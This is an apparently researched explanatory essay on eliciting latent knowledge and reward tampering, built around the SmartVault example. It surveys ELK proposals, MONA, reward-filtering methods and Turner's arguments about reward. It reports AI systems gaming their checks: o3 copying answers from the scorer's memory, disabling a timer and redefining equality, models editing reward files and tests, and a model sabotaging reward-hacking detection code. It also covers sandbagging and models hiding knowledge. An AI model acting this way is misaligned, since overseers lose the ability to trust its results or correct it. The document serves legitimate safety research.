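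The builder could try to widen human understanding with AI assistants that do science and explain their results. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest and work well. They worry that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to improve its predictions, may pick up useful knowledge far more efficiently than any process that people can follow. Their example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A future version that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might cost much more to train than one that only predicts shapes. They want a method that adds little to the cost of training, because developers would have a reason not to use an expensive one.

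People might instead adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, regardless of how gradient descent found it. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case the operator could predict the footage but couldn't label anything else.

### Sensors that the predictor never sees

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a cheaper way to get better labels. The owner installs a second set of sensors, such as extra microphones and seismographs, and doesn't train the predictor to forecast their readings. The people who label the training cases see those readings, and may notice tampering that didn't show up on the first set.

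The counterexample is a simulator that imagines a person looking at both the original sensors and the hidden ones. It has to guess what the hidden sensors would show, but that may not take much more computation than predicting the original ones. It also has to know roughly what the hidden sensors are, which the AI might learn by finding them or by studying where the owner has put sensors before. Its guesses don't have to be exact. When it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can imagine the reading and assume the person saw it.

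One variation trains a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, so that people can consult thousands of sensors that nobody has built. But all the training examples come from sensors that exist. Given the description of a microphone that doesn't exist, the model might predict whatever would end up in the dataset if somebody entered that description by mistake. And if the vault's AI tampers with every sensor it finds, a tampered reading is arguably the correct prediction, since the AI would have found the microphone if it had existed.

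The owner could also ask a second AI to design an experiment that exposes the fraud, perhaps by building an X-ray machine to look at the pedestal. But the second AI could use the experiment to tamper with the room and create signs of fraud where there was none. The owner might allow for this by counting the steps in the experiment, on the theory that exposing an existing fraud should take fewer steps than staging a new one.

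The Center's post gives a counterexample in which tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo. Tampering that lasts 200 steps takes 10 to undo, so the test catches it easily. But tampering that lasts 2,600 steps takes 250 to undo, which is more than the 200 steps it takes to stage a fraud in an untouched vault. The most thoroughly corrupted vault would therefore look safer than an untouched one.

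These scenarios are strange, and the post claims only that such failures are possible. Held-out sensors are still worth installing today, because a reporter that imitates a person with more instruments will report more kinds of tampering, even if it never becomes a direct translator.

### Penalties for large or slow reporters

Better labels may never separate the human simulator from the direct translator, so the builder can also use differences in how the two reporters work. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator only has to map the predictor's variables to human concepts. Training that penalises complexity might therefore produce the translator.

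But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while a person's model of the world stays the same size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human's model takes a million parameters to write down and the dictionary takes one parameter for every thousand variables in the predictor. The penalty then favours the direct translator until the predictor has a billion variables, and the human simulator after that.

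A penalty on computing time looks better. The predictor has already worked out what happens, and the direct translator can reuse that work, whereas the human simulator has to infer a belief from the video each time. This advantage might even increase as predictors grow. It disappears if the training cases are easy enough for the simulator to settle quickly, because the simulator's computing time then stays fixed while the translator's keeps rising. Christiano and colleagues considered this the most promising proposal up to that point, and they couldn't rule out a clever set of training cases that would keep the direct translator faster.

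"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft takes place. The simulator usually has to wait for the finished footage to see whether a person would notice. The counterexample is a careful robber who first fixes the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and then steals the stone only if nobody is around. Once the camera is fixed, the owner's belief is settled, but the theft may or may not happen. The simulator can then answer "yes" before the translator can answer at all, so the penalty favours the simulator.

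None of the proposals survived the game, but the report ends optimistically. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance that progress within a year would qualitatively change how the problem looked. His co-authors held different views. Several of the penalties had made the human simulator's task harder, and it was no longer clear to them that the problem had a fundamental obstacle.

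### The impossibility theorem and its assumptions

Four and a half years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) put the dispute in mathematical terms in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, as did the earlier paper on reward tampering. Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers.

They distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest answers, which give the value the agent's own model of the world rates most probable. A football referee relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. They prove that, in almost all environments that meet certain technical conditions, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones if the agent is sufficiently capable and its observations settle the question. Rewarding truthful answers would then reward honesty, if whoever gives the rewards can recognise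 the truth.

Two theorems cover evaluators who can't always judge answers correctly. In the first, the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that performs optimally in training is then dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer whenever that differs from its own best guess. The paper calls such an agent an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of the human simulator.

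A simulator can expect to outscore a truthful reporter only if the evaluator's errors are predictable. Suppose an evaluator mislabels 5% of yes-or-no cases at random. A reporter that always gives the right answer matches 95% of the labels, and no other reporter can expect to do better. If the evaluator instead misses every fake of one recognisable kind, and those fakes make up 5% of the cases, the truthful reporter still matches 95% of the labels, but a simulator matches every label.

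The second theorem, the impossibility result, applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in a situation that training doesn't cover. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goals of giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. The same answers satisfy both goals throughout training, but different answers satisfy them afterwards, as with the two reporters in the table.

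The proof assumes that the agent and the developers share one set of variables, so "diamond" means the same thing to both. It also assumes that the agent is never wrong about what it observes and that every question asks for the value of a single variable. These assumptions mostly make honest reporting easier, so they don't explain the failure.

The theorem depends on an assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem therefore shows that the developers can't be certain which agent they will get, but not how likely each one is. A method that produced an honest reporter 99 times in 100 could still count as indifferent. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as a penalty on computing time that really did favour the direct translator, or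 feedback based on the model's internal workings, which the paper recommends trying. The title overstates the result, though the theorem does show that flawless labels on easy cases can't guarantee honesty on hard ones.

### Whether language models disclose what they know

Researchers can test part of the problem by training a language model to have a piece of knowledge and then seeing whether anyone can extract it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models that act on a fact but deny knowing it. One model gives advice that fits a user of a particular gender, but when asked about the user's gender, it says it doesn't have that information. Others conceal a secret word or an instruction in code.

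A second, smaller language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret using various techniques, many of which improved its guesses. In every setting, the most effective techniques had the auditor write the start of a reply and the audited model continue it. Methods that read the audited model's internal activity also helped consistently, but less.

A denial is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The experiment is easier than the vault in one respect, because Cywiński and colleagues had planted the secrets and could check every guess. An owner who got a "no" from the SmartVault would have to decide whether to believe it. The experiment is harder in another respect, because the models had been trained to conceal the answer, whereas a reporter might never have learned to give it.

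OpenAI has tried rewarding disclosure directly. After finishing a task, its model writes a "confession" that lists what a good answer required and whether the model met each requirement. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the main task. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is then usually the easiest way to earn reward for the confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating earns more reward on the task, but in the confession the model can point to the cheat. If the judge confirms such an admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward in the confession, even if a lie would fool the judge half the time.

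One experiment tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The tasks asked for sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, which is a small false reading. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing failures in the main answers. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

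This is good evidence that a fallible evaluator can train honest reports about failures that are easy to check once somebody points them out. But if the tampering in the vault is undetectable, an owner who hears "the diamond is glass" may have no way to confirm it, and a judge who can't confirm a confession can't reliably reward it. Confession training would still help with all the frauds that look fine at first but that people can recognize on inspection, and there are more of these than people can catch unaided.

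The results were also uneven. On a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, training seemed to make confessions worse. Barak and colleagues found that the model mostly admitted giving wrong answers in these cases but did not say it had done so to avoid a score that would stop its deployment. They add that a model might confess honestly when asked about one thing and still omit another that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* attributes most failed confessions to confusion, for instance over ambiguous instructions, rather than to an attempt to mislead.

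A different idea is to tell the model how easily its evaluator can be fooled. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. During training, rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen, which described an evaluator that was not suggestible at all.

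The share of false agreement fell to 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained on the same rewards without labels. This approach is close to asking a human simulator to simulate somebody who can't be fooled, which would be as good as a direct translator if it worked. But the model learned to follow the label in only six of nine training runs, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as before. Training had also included many cases in which the reward for false agreement was below 1, so honesty already earned a higher reward with the less suggestible evaluators. To follow the new label, the model had to extend a pattern it had seen. Harris and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept, and the task was single-digit addition, which the model could clearly do.

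### Whether to design for the worst case

A practical developer might object that the breaker's task is too easy. Engineers don't reject a lock because they can imagine a burglar opening it, and a training method that produces honest reporters in every system anyone builds would be a great success, even if it would fail in many possible worlds. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* concedes part of this by saying that finding the most probable failures and estimating their probability would also be interesting, but it doesn't attempt either.

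Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may fail soon after systems pass that level, and that developers might then have too little time to invent another. Experiments on today's models may not reveal the problem, because the models can't yet do the things that would break the method. They add that theorists can try out many training strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and that even a failed strategy can show experimenters what to watch for. These are good reasons for some people to do worst-case research, but not for a developer to turn down a method that works on current systems.

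In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced that he was running the Center again and described its work as a backup plan. He gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. On that estimate, the practical developer is probably right, although Christiano adds that workable methods may still fail because people apply them badly.

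The Alignment Research Center's plan has also changed. The Center now aims to explain a neural network's behaviour in training from the network's internals, and to use that explanation to predict what the network will do elsewhere. Its earlier work on mechanistic anomaly detection also looked inside the model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains "mechanistic" as a rule against assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Trusting a reporter on hard cases because it did well on easy ones breaks that rule.

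*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points to a difficulty with the new plan. An explanation must cover a scheming mechanism that contributes nothing to the model's performance in training, without spending effort on everything else in the model that contributes nothing. In the discussion, a researcher who had returned to the Center replied that it had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025, but acknowledged that the critic might not find them comforting.

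Christiano is fairly confident that good explanations of neural networks exist. He gives less than even odds that finding them is feasible, and about a 10% chance that the Center achieves its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His 50% estimate in 2021 was for a different question, whether a solution exists at all. He thinks that if the bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

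## The view that training need not produce a system that pursues good readings

The SmartVault's designers built it to search for plans with good predicted readings. Hardened sensors and honest reporters are both ways of coping with that search. Other researchers question whether training would produce such a search. A trained system might guard the diamond out of habit, or because it has come to care about diamonds, without comparing plans by how the footage will look.

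### Reward as a shaper of habits

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made the best-known case for this view in 2022, arguing that trained systems generally do not try to get reward. He notes that in policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, the reward only controls how the algorithm adjusts the network. Nothing in this procedure gives the network the goal of getting more reward. Turner compares reward to a chisel that cuts habits of thought into the network.

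His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about trash and bins, so training strengthens those calculations. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would strengthen button-pressing, and a robot that spent all its time pressing the button would put away no trash.

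Turner also rejects the argument that selecting for high reward must produce a system that wants reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that the main goal of their lives. Selection for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, rewarding a system for reaching the goal favours seeking red objects as much as seeking the goal.

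This last point should worry the vault's owner as well as reassure them. As long as the camera shows a diamond only when there is one, training can't distinguish an AI that cares about diamonds from one that cares about footage. Turner's argument shows that training need not produce an AI that cares about footage, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one that cares about diamonds.

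### Tampering that nobody has tried

Trial-and-error training can reward only what the system does, so a system that never tries tampering never gets rewarded for it. Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually find the best policy, but only if it keeps trying every action. Turner points out that a real machine that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

A small calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose one adjustable number in a network sets the probability *p* that it uses the façade instead of the honest defence. With the scores from the earlier vault example, an average training update changes the log-odds of the façade, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by

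step size × *p*(1 − *p*) × (0.995 − 0.97).

When *p* is tiny, the change is tiny too, because the façade rarely appears in the trials. The table assumes a step size of 1.

| Initial chance of using the façade | Updates until the network uses it half the time |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 530 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 40,500 |
| 1 in a million | about 40 million |

Real training is less thorough than this average suggests. Most batches of trials would contain no façade, and rewarding the honest plan in those batches could make the façade even less likely.

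But the calculation also shows that rarity only delays the façade, so very long training can still produce it. Tampering that is easy to stumble on takes much less training to discover, and competence at the real task can make stumbling on it more likely. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach for targets, and added a hidden "button" that gave 50 points if the arm's tip stayed in one small region for 15 consecutive steps. Random movements were very unlikely to keep it there that long. But the targets appeared in random places, and when one landed inside the region, an arm that held still at its target would also press the button. The ordinary learning algorithm consistently discovered the trick this way.

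The exploration argument also fails for a system that plans with a predictor, because the planner can give a high score to a façade that nobody has tried. Turner limited his analysis to methods without such planning, and he agrees that the theoretical agent AIXI would seize control of its reward. For systems in between, he thought the outcome probably depended on how much they rely on search when choosing actions.

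Turner later acknowledged that language models weaken the argument in another way. In 2022 he assumed that a system would form most of its habits before it learned what reward was. But language models learn about reward and cheating from text before reinforcement learning begins, so the relevant thoughts are already there for it to strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't become a system's main aim unless somebody trains or instructs the system to seek reward.

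### Rewarding one step at a time

Relying on a system not to think of tampering is risky, so some researchers have designed training methods that would not reinforce tampering even if the system tried it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed one such method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*, 2025). They tested it in several settings, including a grid game called Camera Dropbox that closely resembles the vault.

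The game has a four-by-four board with two boxes on it and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push only one box into the hole. A camera looks along the bottom row towards the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers' own scoring, which the agent never sees, subtracts a point for the second box. The agent can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

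Suppose the honest solution takes 5 steps and the trick takes 15. The honest solution then earns 0.95 and the trick earns 1.85, although the designers would score the trick at −0.15. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows it, so the push that blocks the camera gets credit for both boxes.

MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. For the push that blocks the camera, this works as follows:

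1. The agent pushes a box into the camera's line of sight and immediately loses 0.01.
2. The overseer asks whether this push helps to get one box into the hole. Suppose it is a detour, after which the honest solution would take 9 more steps. The overseer approves it at 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.
3. The training algorithm scores the push at 0.91 − 0.01 = 0.90. A useful push, with 4 steps left afterwards, scores 0.96 − 0.01 = 0.95.
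4. If the agent later gets a second box past the blocked camera, that later push earns its point, but none of the credit goes back to the push that blocked the camera.

| First push | Score in ordinary training | Score under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the hole | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| In front of the camera | 1.85 | 0.90 |

An agent would gain nothing in training by placing the box there if the overseer saw no good reason for it. This would be true even if the agent fully understood the trick and the overseer didn't notice that the box blocks the camera.

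Farquhar and colleagues trained small neural networks on the game with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the released results. In those results, after ordinary training, the agent used the trick 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and an ideal approval score, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

MONA might have succeeded only by steering the agent away from ever trying to block the camera. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked it. MONA removed the habit in about as many training steps as it took to teach the right behaviour from scratch. This is better protection than relying on the trick being rare, because it works even if the agent has already discovered the trick.

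They also varied how many steps ahead the training looked. Longer horizons made the trick more common, though they also helped the agent do the task when the approval scores were poor. In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the harder the trick was, the longer the horizon could be before the agent started using it. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest trick takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

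In a second experiment, a language model wrote the measurements for its own work. It wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then a program that had to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. All ten tests were correct, and the program passed them. MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the program's later success. The resulting model earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

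### What short-sighted training gives up

MONA can't prevent a trick that takes only one step. The blog post *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, mentions a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. Agents also still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. The steps therefore have to be small enough that an agent can't do anything terrible in a single step.

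Christiano and colleagues' SmartVault would fail this requirement badly, because it chooses thousands of commands at once. To use MONA, its owner would have to make it act command by command, with overseers who approve a command only when they can see what it is for. But the owner wanted the SmartVault because some robberies call for defences that nobody can follow, and MONA would remove the incentive for those defences as well as for long façades. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point with a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Human approval would probably never have taught AlphaGo that move. They presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems, and did not recommend it for those of early 2025.

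The approval score also must not depend on actual outcomes. In another test, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided each loan from its summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when approval depended on how the summary looked, but the encoding returned when Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model make the decision and based approval on the result.

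In the vault, overseers therefore can't approve a command by running it and watching the footage. They have to judge in advance whether it makes sense, and overseers who can do that well are expensive. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox with two simple learned classifiers. One predicted intended behaviour, the other predicted hacking, and the difference between their predictions was the approval score. The best run showed no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour.

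This was a small pilot, mostly with one run per setting, and the best run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Training a classifier to predict hacking also requires someone to recognise hacking, which MONA was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Checking each lesson before learning it

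The robot arm with the hidden button comes from research on a different method, Modification-Considering Value Learning. Instead of shortening the agent's horizon, it filters the experiences the agent learns from. It turns the earlier idea of judging plans by the current reward function into a working procedure:

1. The agent acts and receives a reward. If its own reward model predicted roughly that number, the experience goes straight into the training data.
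2. If the reward is surprising, the program copies the learner twice and trains both copies for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. The program simulates how each copy would behave, and scores both with the agent's current reward model and its current estimates of future reward.
4. If the copy that learned from the experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent keeps the experience. Otherwise the program discards it and restarts the task.

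When the arm unexpectedly receives 50 points, the copy trained on them starts to hover over the button. The current reward model has learned that the tip should be near the target, so it gives hovering a low score, and the program discards the update.

Opryshko and colleagues also gave two running robots faulty sensors that paid a bonus.

| Simulated robot | What sets off the false reward | Size of the bonus | Training time compared with the ordinary method |
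|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, an arm | Holding the tip over the hidden button for 15 steps | 50, once | 1.8 times |
| Ant, with four legs | Hitting the ground hard at speed, as if overloading a motion sensor | 10 times the contact force | 3.0 times |
| HalfCheetah, a runner | Running fast with its front end too near the ground for an optical sensor | 1 for each millimetre below a reference height | 4.2 times |

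Over ten runs per task, the filtered robots did about as well as robots trained on the true reward. In all three tasks, the starting data came from random movements, which rarely set off the false rewards. In a grid game without this initial data, the filter gave no protection, but a few hundred training steps without hacking were enough to make it work.

These results support the filter less strongly than they seem to, because a simpler method also did well. Opryshko and colleagues fixed the reward model after the initial stage, ignored all later rewards and let the agent learn from all its experience. This also matched training on the true reward for all three robots on average, and for two of the four grid games. In one Ant run, however, the agent exploited errors in the fixed model, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its real performance collapsed. The robot experiments mainly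 show the value of learning the task before the agent finds the faulty sensor.

The filter made a clearer difference in a game where taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present. The agent first trained with the supervisor always present. It kept avoiding the shortcut when the filter was used, but without the filter its true performance fell sharply, and nine of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward.

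The filter did less well in the test closest to a façade, a tomato-watering game in which the agent can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The filter kept the agent out of the bucket only when the researchers supplied a simulation that tracked the real tomatoes. A vault's owner who had such a simulation for the diamond would already be able to tell it from a glass copy.

The method's theoretical guarantee has the same gap. If the agent's scores are always within *ε* of the true value, the filter rejects any lesson that would lower true performance by more than 2*ε*. Suppose the agent's current model values the façade in the earlier example at 0.995 when its real security is 0.40. Then *ε* is at least 0.595, so the guarantee covers only losses greater than 1.19, which are impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

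### Aims other than good readings

A system that doesn't pursue good readings may still pursue something its owner doesn't want. In Christiano's story about ever-better sensors, the AI systems keep trying to make things look good to people, but he described two other aims that training might have produced. One is to score well in training itself. A system with this aim would care about the data fed to a copy of itself, so it would have to seize only the machines running that copy, which is easier than corrupting every sensor at once. The other is an unrelated aim that leads the system to behave well in training so that it will have power later. Such a system could leave every camera working, as long as nobody could act on what the cameras showed.

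Christiano thought both aims would lead to broadly similar stories, though he saw more technical ways out of them. Extra sensors would help less, because a camera that shows a robbery in progress is useful only while the owner can still stop it.

### Selection without a goal

The main reply to Turner is that training on measured results can favour tampering whatever the system "wants". Camera Dropbox is an example. It used PPO, which belongs to the family of algorithms that Turner analysed, to train a small network. It's hard to believe that this network had any idea of reward or wished to deceive a camera. It blocked the camera because games in which it did so scored higher, and training strengthened the moves that led to those scores.

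Turner can accept this result. He distinguishes a system that seeks the reward signal for its own sake from one that meets a specification in unintended ways, and says his argument was only about the first. He considers the second common in language models. But a vault's owner loses the diamond in either case, so his conclusion is less reassuring than it first appears.

Christiano also disputes the narrower claim. In reply to Turner, he agreed that trained systems are probably not pure optimisers of anything. But he expects that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing actions because they lead to reward than by trying to do the task, so training should favour the first approach over time. He argued that limited exploration could teach a system to care about the task instead only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which is an extremely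 strong condition. If overseers sometimes reward failures that look like successes, the two aims earn different rewards once the system encounters such a case.

Turner has described a result that would prove him wrong. Across varied tasks, an AI trained by standard reinforcement learning would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. It would have to get the reward by interfering with the reward signal, without having been instructed or trained to seek reward.

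The distinction would matter most to the vault's owner when the equipment changed. If the owner installed a camera whose footage couldn't be looped, an AI with only a habit of looping footage would send the same commands as before, and the next theft would show up on screen, whereas an AI that pursued good readings would look for a way to fool the new camera.

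## What trained systems have done when they could alter their measurements

Some trained systems have learned to fake good readings, whether or not they pursue such readings. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, trained simulated robots by having people choose the better of two short video clips. One robot, which was supposed to grasp a ball, learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The camera worked perfectly, so this was a façade. The researchers then drew thick lines in the scene to help the judges see depth. They reported the trick as an anecdote and did not say how often it happened. The robot had no means of altering the camera, so a misleading pose was the only kind of fake it could learn.

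In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, from agreeing with a user's politics to marking unfinished checklist items as done. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the file that computed its own reward. The model tampered with its reward in the 45 cases mentioned earlier, and in 7 of them it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit.

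Editing the reward file is tampering with the scoring program. Changing the tests is sensor tampering, and it happened about once in 4,700 trials. The researchers designed the earlier tasks to teach cheating and left the reward file accessible to the model. The counts therefore show that a model that learns mild cheating can go on to severe cheating, but not how often a model with ordinary training would do so.

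### A button that satisfies the agent

Researchers can make cleaner comparisons with simple agents in small games, because they can train the same agent with and without a way to tamper. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) did this with PPO, the standard training algorithm also used in the Camera Dropbox experiment. In the main game, DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and slightly less the longer it takes.

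Metoyer added a second reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little with every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's total drive is the sum of the squares of the needs,

*D* = *h*₁² + *h*₂² + *h*₃²,

and each step pays the agent however much *D* has fallen, or charges it however much *D* has risen. Over a whole game these payments add up to *D* at the start minus *D* at the end. Since *D* starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't go below zero, no agent can earn more than 0.75 this way.

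Some agents also had a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it immediately earns the full 0.75, but later presses earn little. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, 16 steps later each need is 0.1 and the agent has lost 0.03 in small penalties, so another press only recovers that 0.03. Solving the game in 20 steps would add about 0.97. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that the best solution always earned at least 1.46 in total, nearly twice what any failed game could earn. The best strategy is to press the button once or twice and still solve the game.

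The trained agents mostly didn't solve it. The table also covers a second game, KeyCorridor, and training with and without rescaling each batch of training signals.

| Game | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Runs that solved it without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
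| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Pressing the button is sensor tampering, since it overwrites the quantities the program uses to calculate the reward. All 80 DoorKey runs with the button met Metoyer's definition of tampering and pressed it more than five times per game. This means very little, because a failed game lasts more than 600 steps, and an agent that picked among its seven actions at random would press the button about 91 times in 640 steps. In the first row of the table, the trained agents pressed it on 6.1% of steps, less than half as often as a random agent. With faster-growing needs and the same rescaling, they pressed it on 27% of steps.

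Metoyer therefore makes the more modest claim that the algorithm failed to learn the game and the agents' choices stayed close to random. This failure differs from the vault planner's because an honest solution would have scored higher here, but the agents never learned it. An easy source of good readings can apparently interfere with learning even when using it is a poor strategy. With rescaling on, agents that had no needs solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, so a satisfaction signal that agents could raise themselves was worse than having no signal.

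A small penalty for pressing the button fixed the problem. Agents solved the game in 3 of 20 runs when the penalty was 0.01 per press, and in all 20 when it was 0.1. Metoyer had predicted in writing that the agents would keep tampering at 0.1, and reported that this prediction was wrong. But the software penalized every press, while the owner of a vault can penalize only the tampering that somebody detects.

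A reward design found by automatic search also worked much worse when agents had a reset button. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used two automatic search methods to test 240 reward designs of the same general kind, all without a button. One of the winning designs helped agents learn a game not used in the search. Metoyer then trained new DoorKey agents with this design, with and without a free reset button. All 20 runs solved the game without the button, but only 4 of 20 did with it. Average success over all of training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 of agents trained on the game's own reward alone.

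Late in training, these agents also pressed the button less often than chance, and Metoyer ran the test on only one game with one reward. Still, the search couldn't favour rewards that survive tampering, because nothing in it could tamper. Developers who choose a training method by its performance in sealed test environments have the same problem.

### Programs that pass their own tests

Language models can find ways to tamper with their measurements that nobody set up for them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave software and AI research tasks to OpenAI's model o3 and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program o3 wrote searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also switched off the step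 that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the program seemed to take almost no time.

Disabling the timer's wait is sensor hacking, whereas copying the answer is a different kind of cheating because it leaves the sensors unchanged. o3 also hacked a sensor when it redefined "equals" so that the scorer's comparison of its output with the correct answer always returned true. In a programming contest, it replaced the evaluator with a version that reported success for every program.

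How often this happened depended on the task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It cheated in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks every run eventually cheated. METR suggests that the model may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, but the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different.

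These rates are probably too low. METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, they agreed on two cases, and each also found cases the other missed.

o3 seemed able to tell that it was cheating. METR showed o3 its plan for the graphics task and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, METR tried different added instructions, including one not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of the 20 runs with each. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thinks it could probably tell that this scenario was contrived. Human testers, whom METR paid more for better scores, had used such a trick only once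 that METR knew of.

METR doesn't use its scores to train o3, so raising them earned the model no reward. The behaviour must have come from its earlier training. This is equally consistent with Turner's view that training reinforces habits and with the possibility that o3 learned to pursue high scores and doesn't distinguish METR's from its developer's.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic released in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had learned only to predict text and taught it about some ways of cheating on programming tests. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training programme that they knew were open to those tricks. For example, a program could quit early with a code that means "all tests passed". As expected, the model learned to cheat, again by altering its sensors.

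The model also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and gave deceptive accounts of its goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code about 12% of the time. This is the most worrying result for an overseer, because the model was trying to weaken a tool that would later have been used to detect cheating, even though the task offered no reward for doing so.

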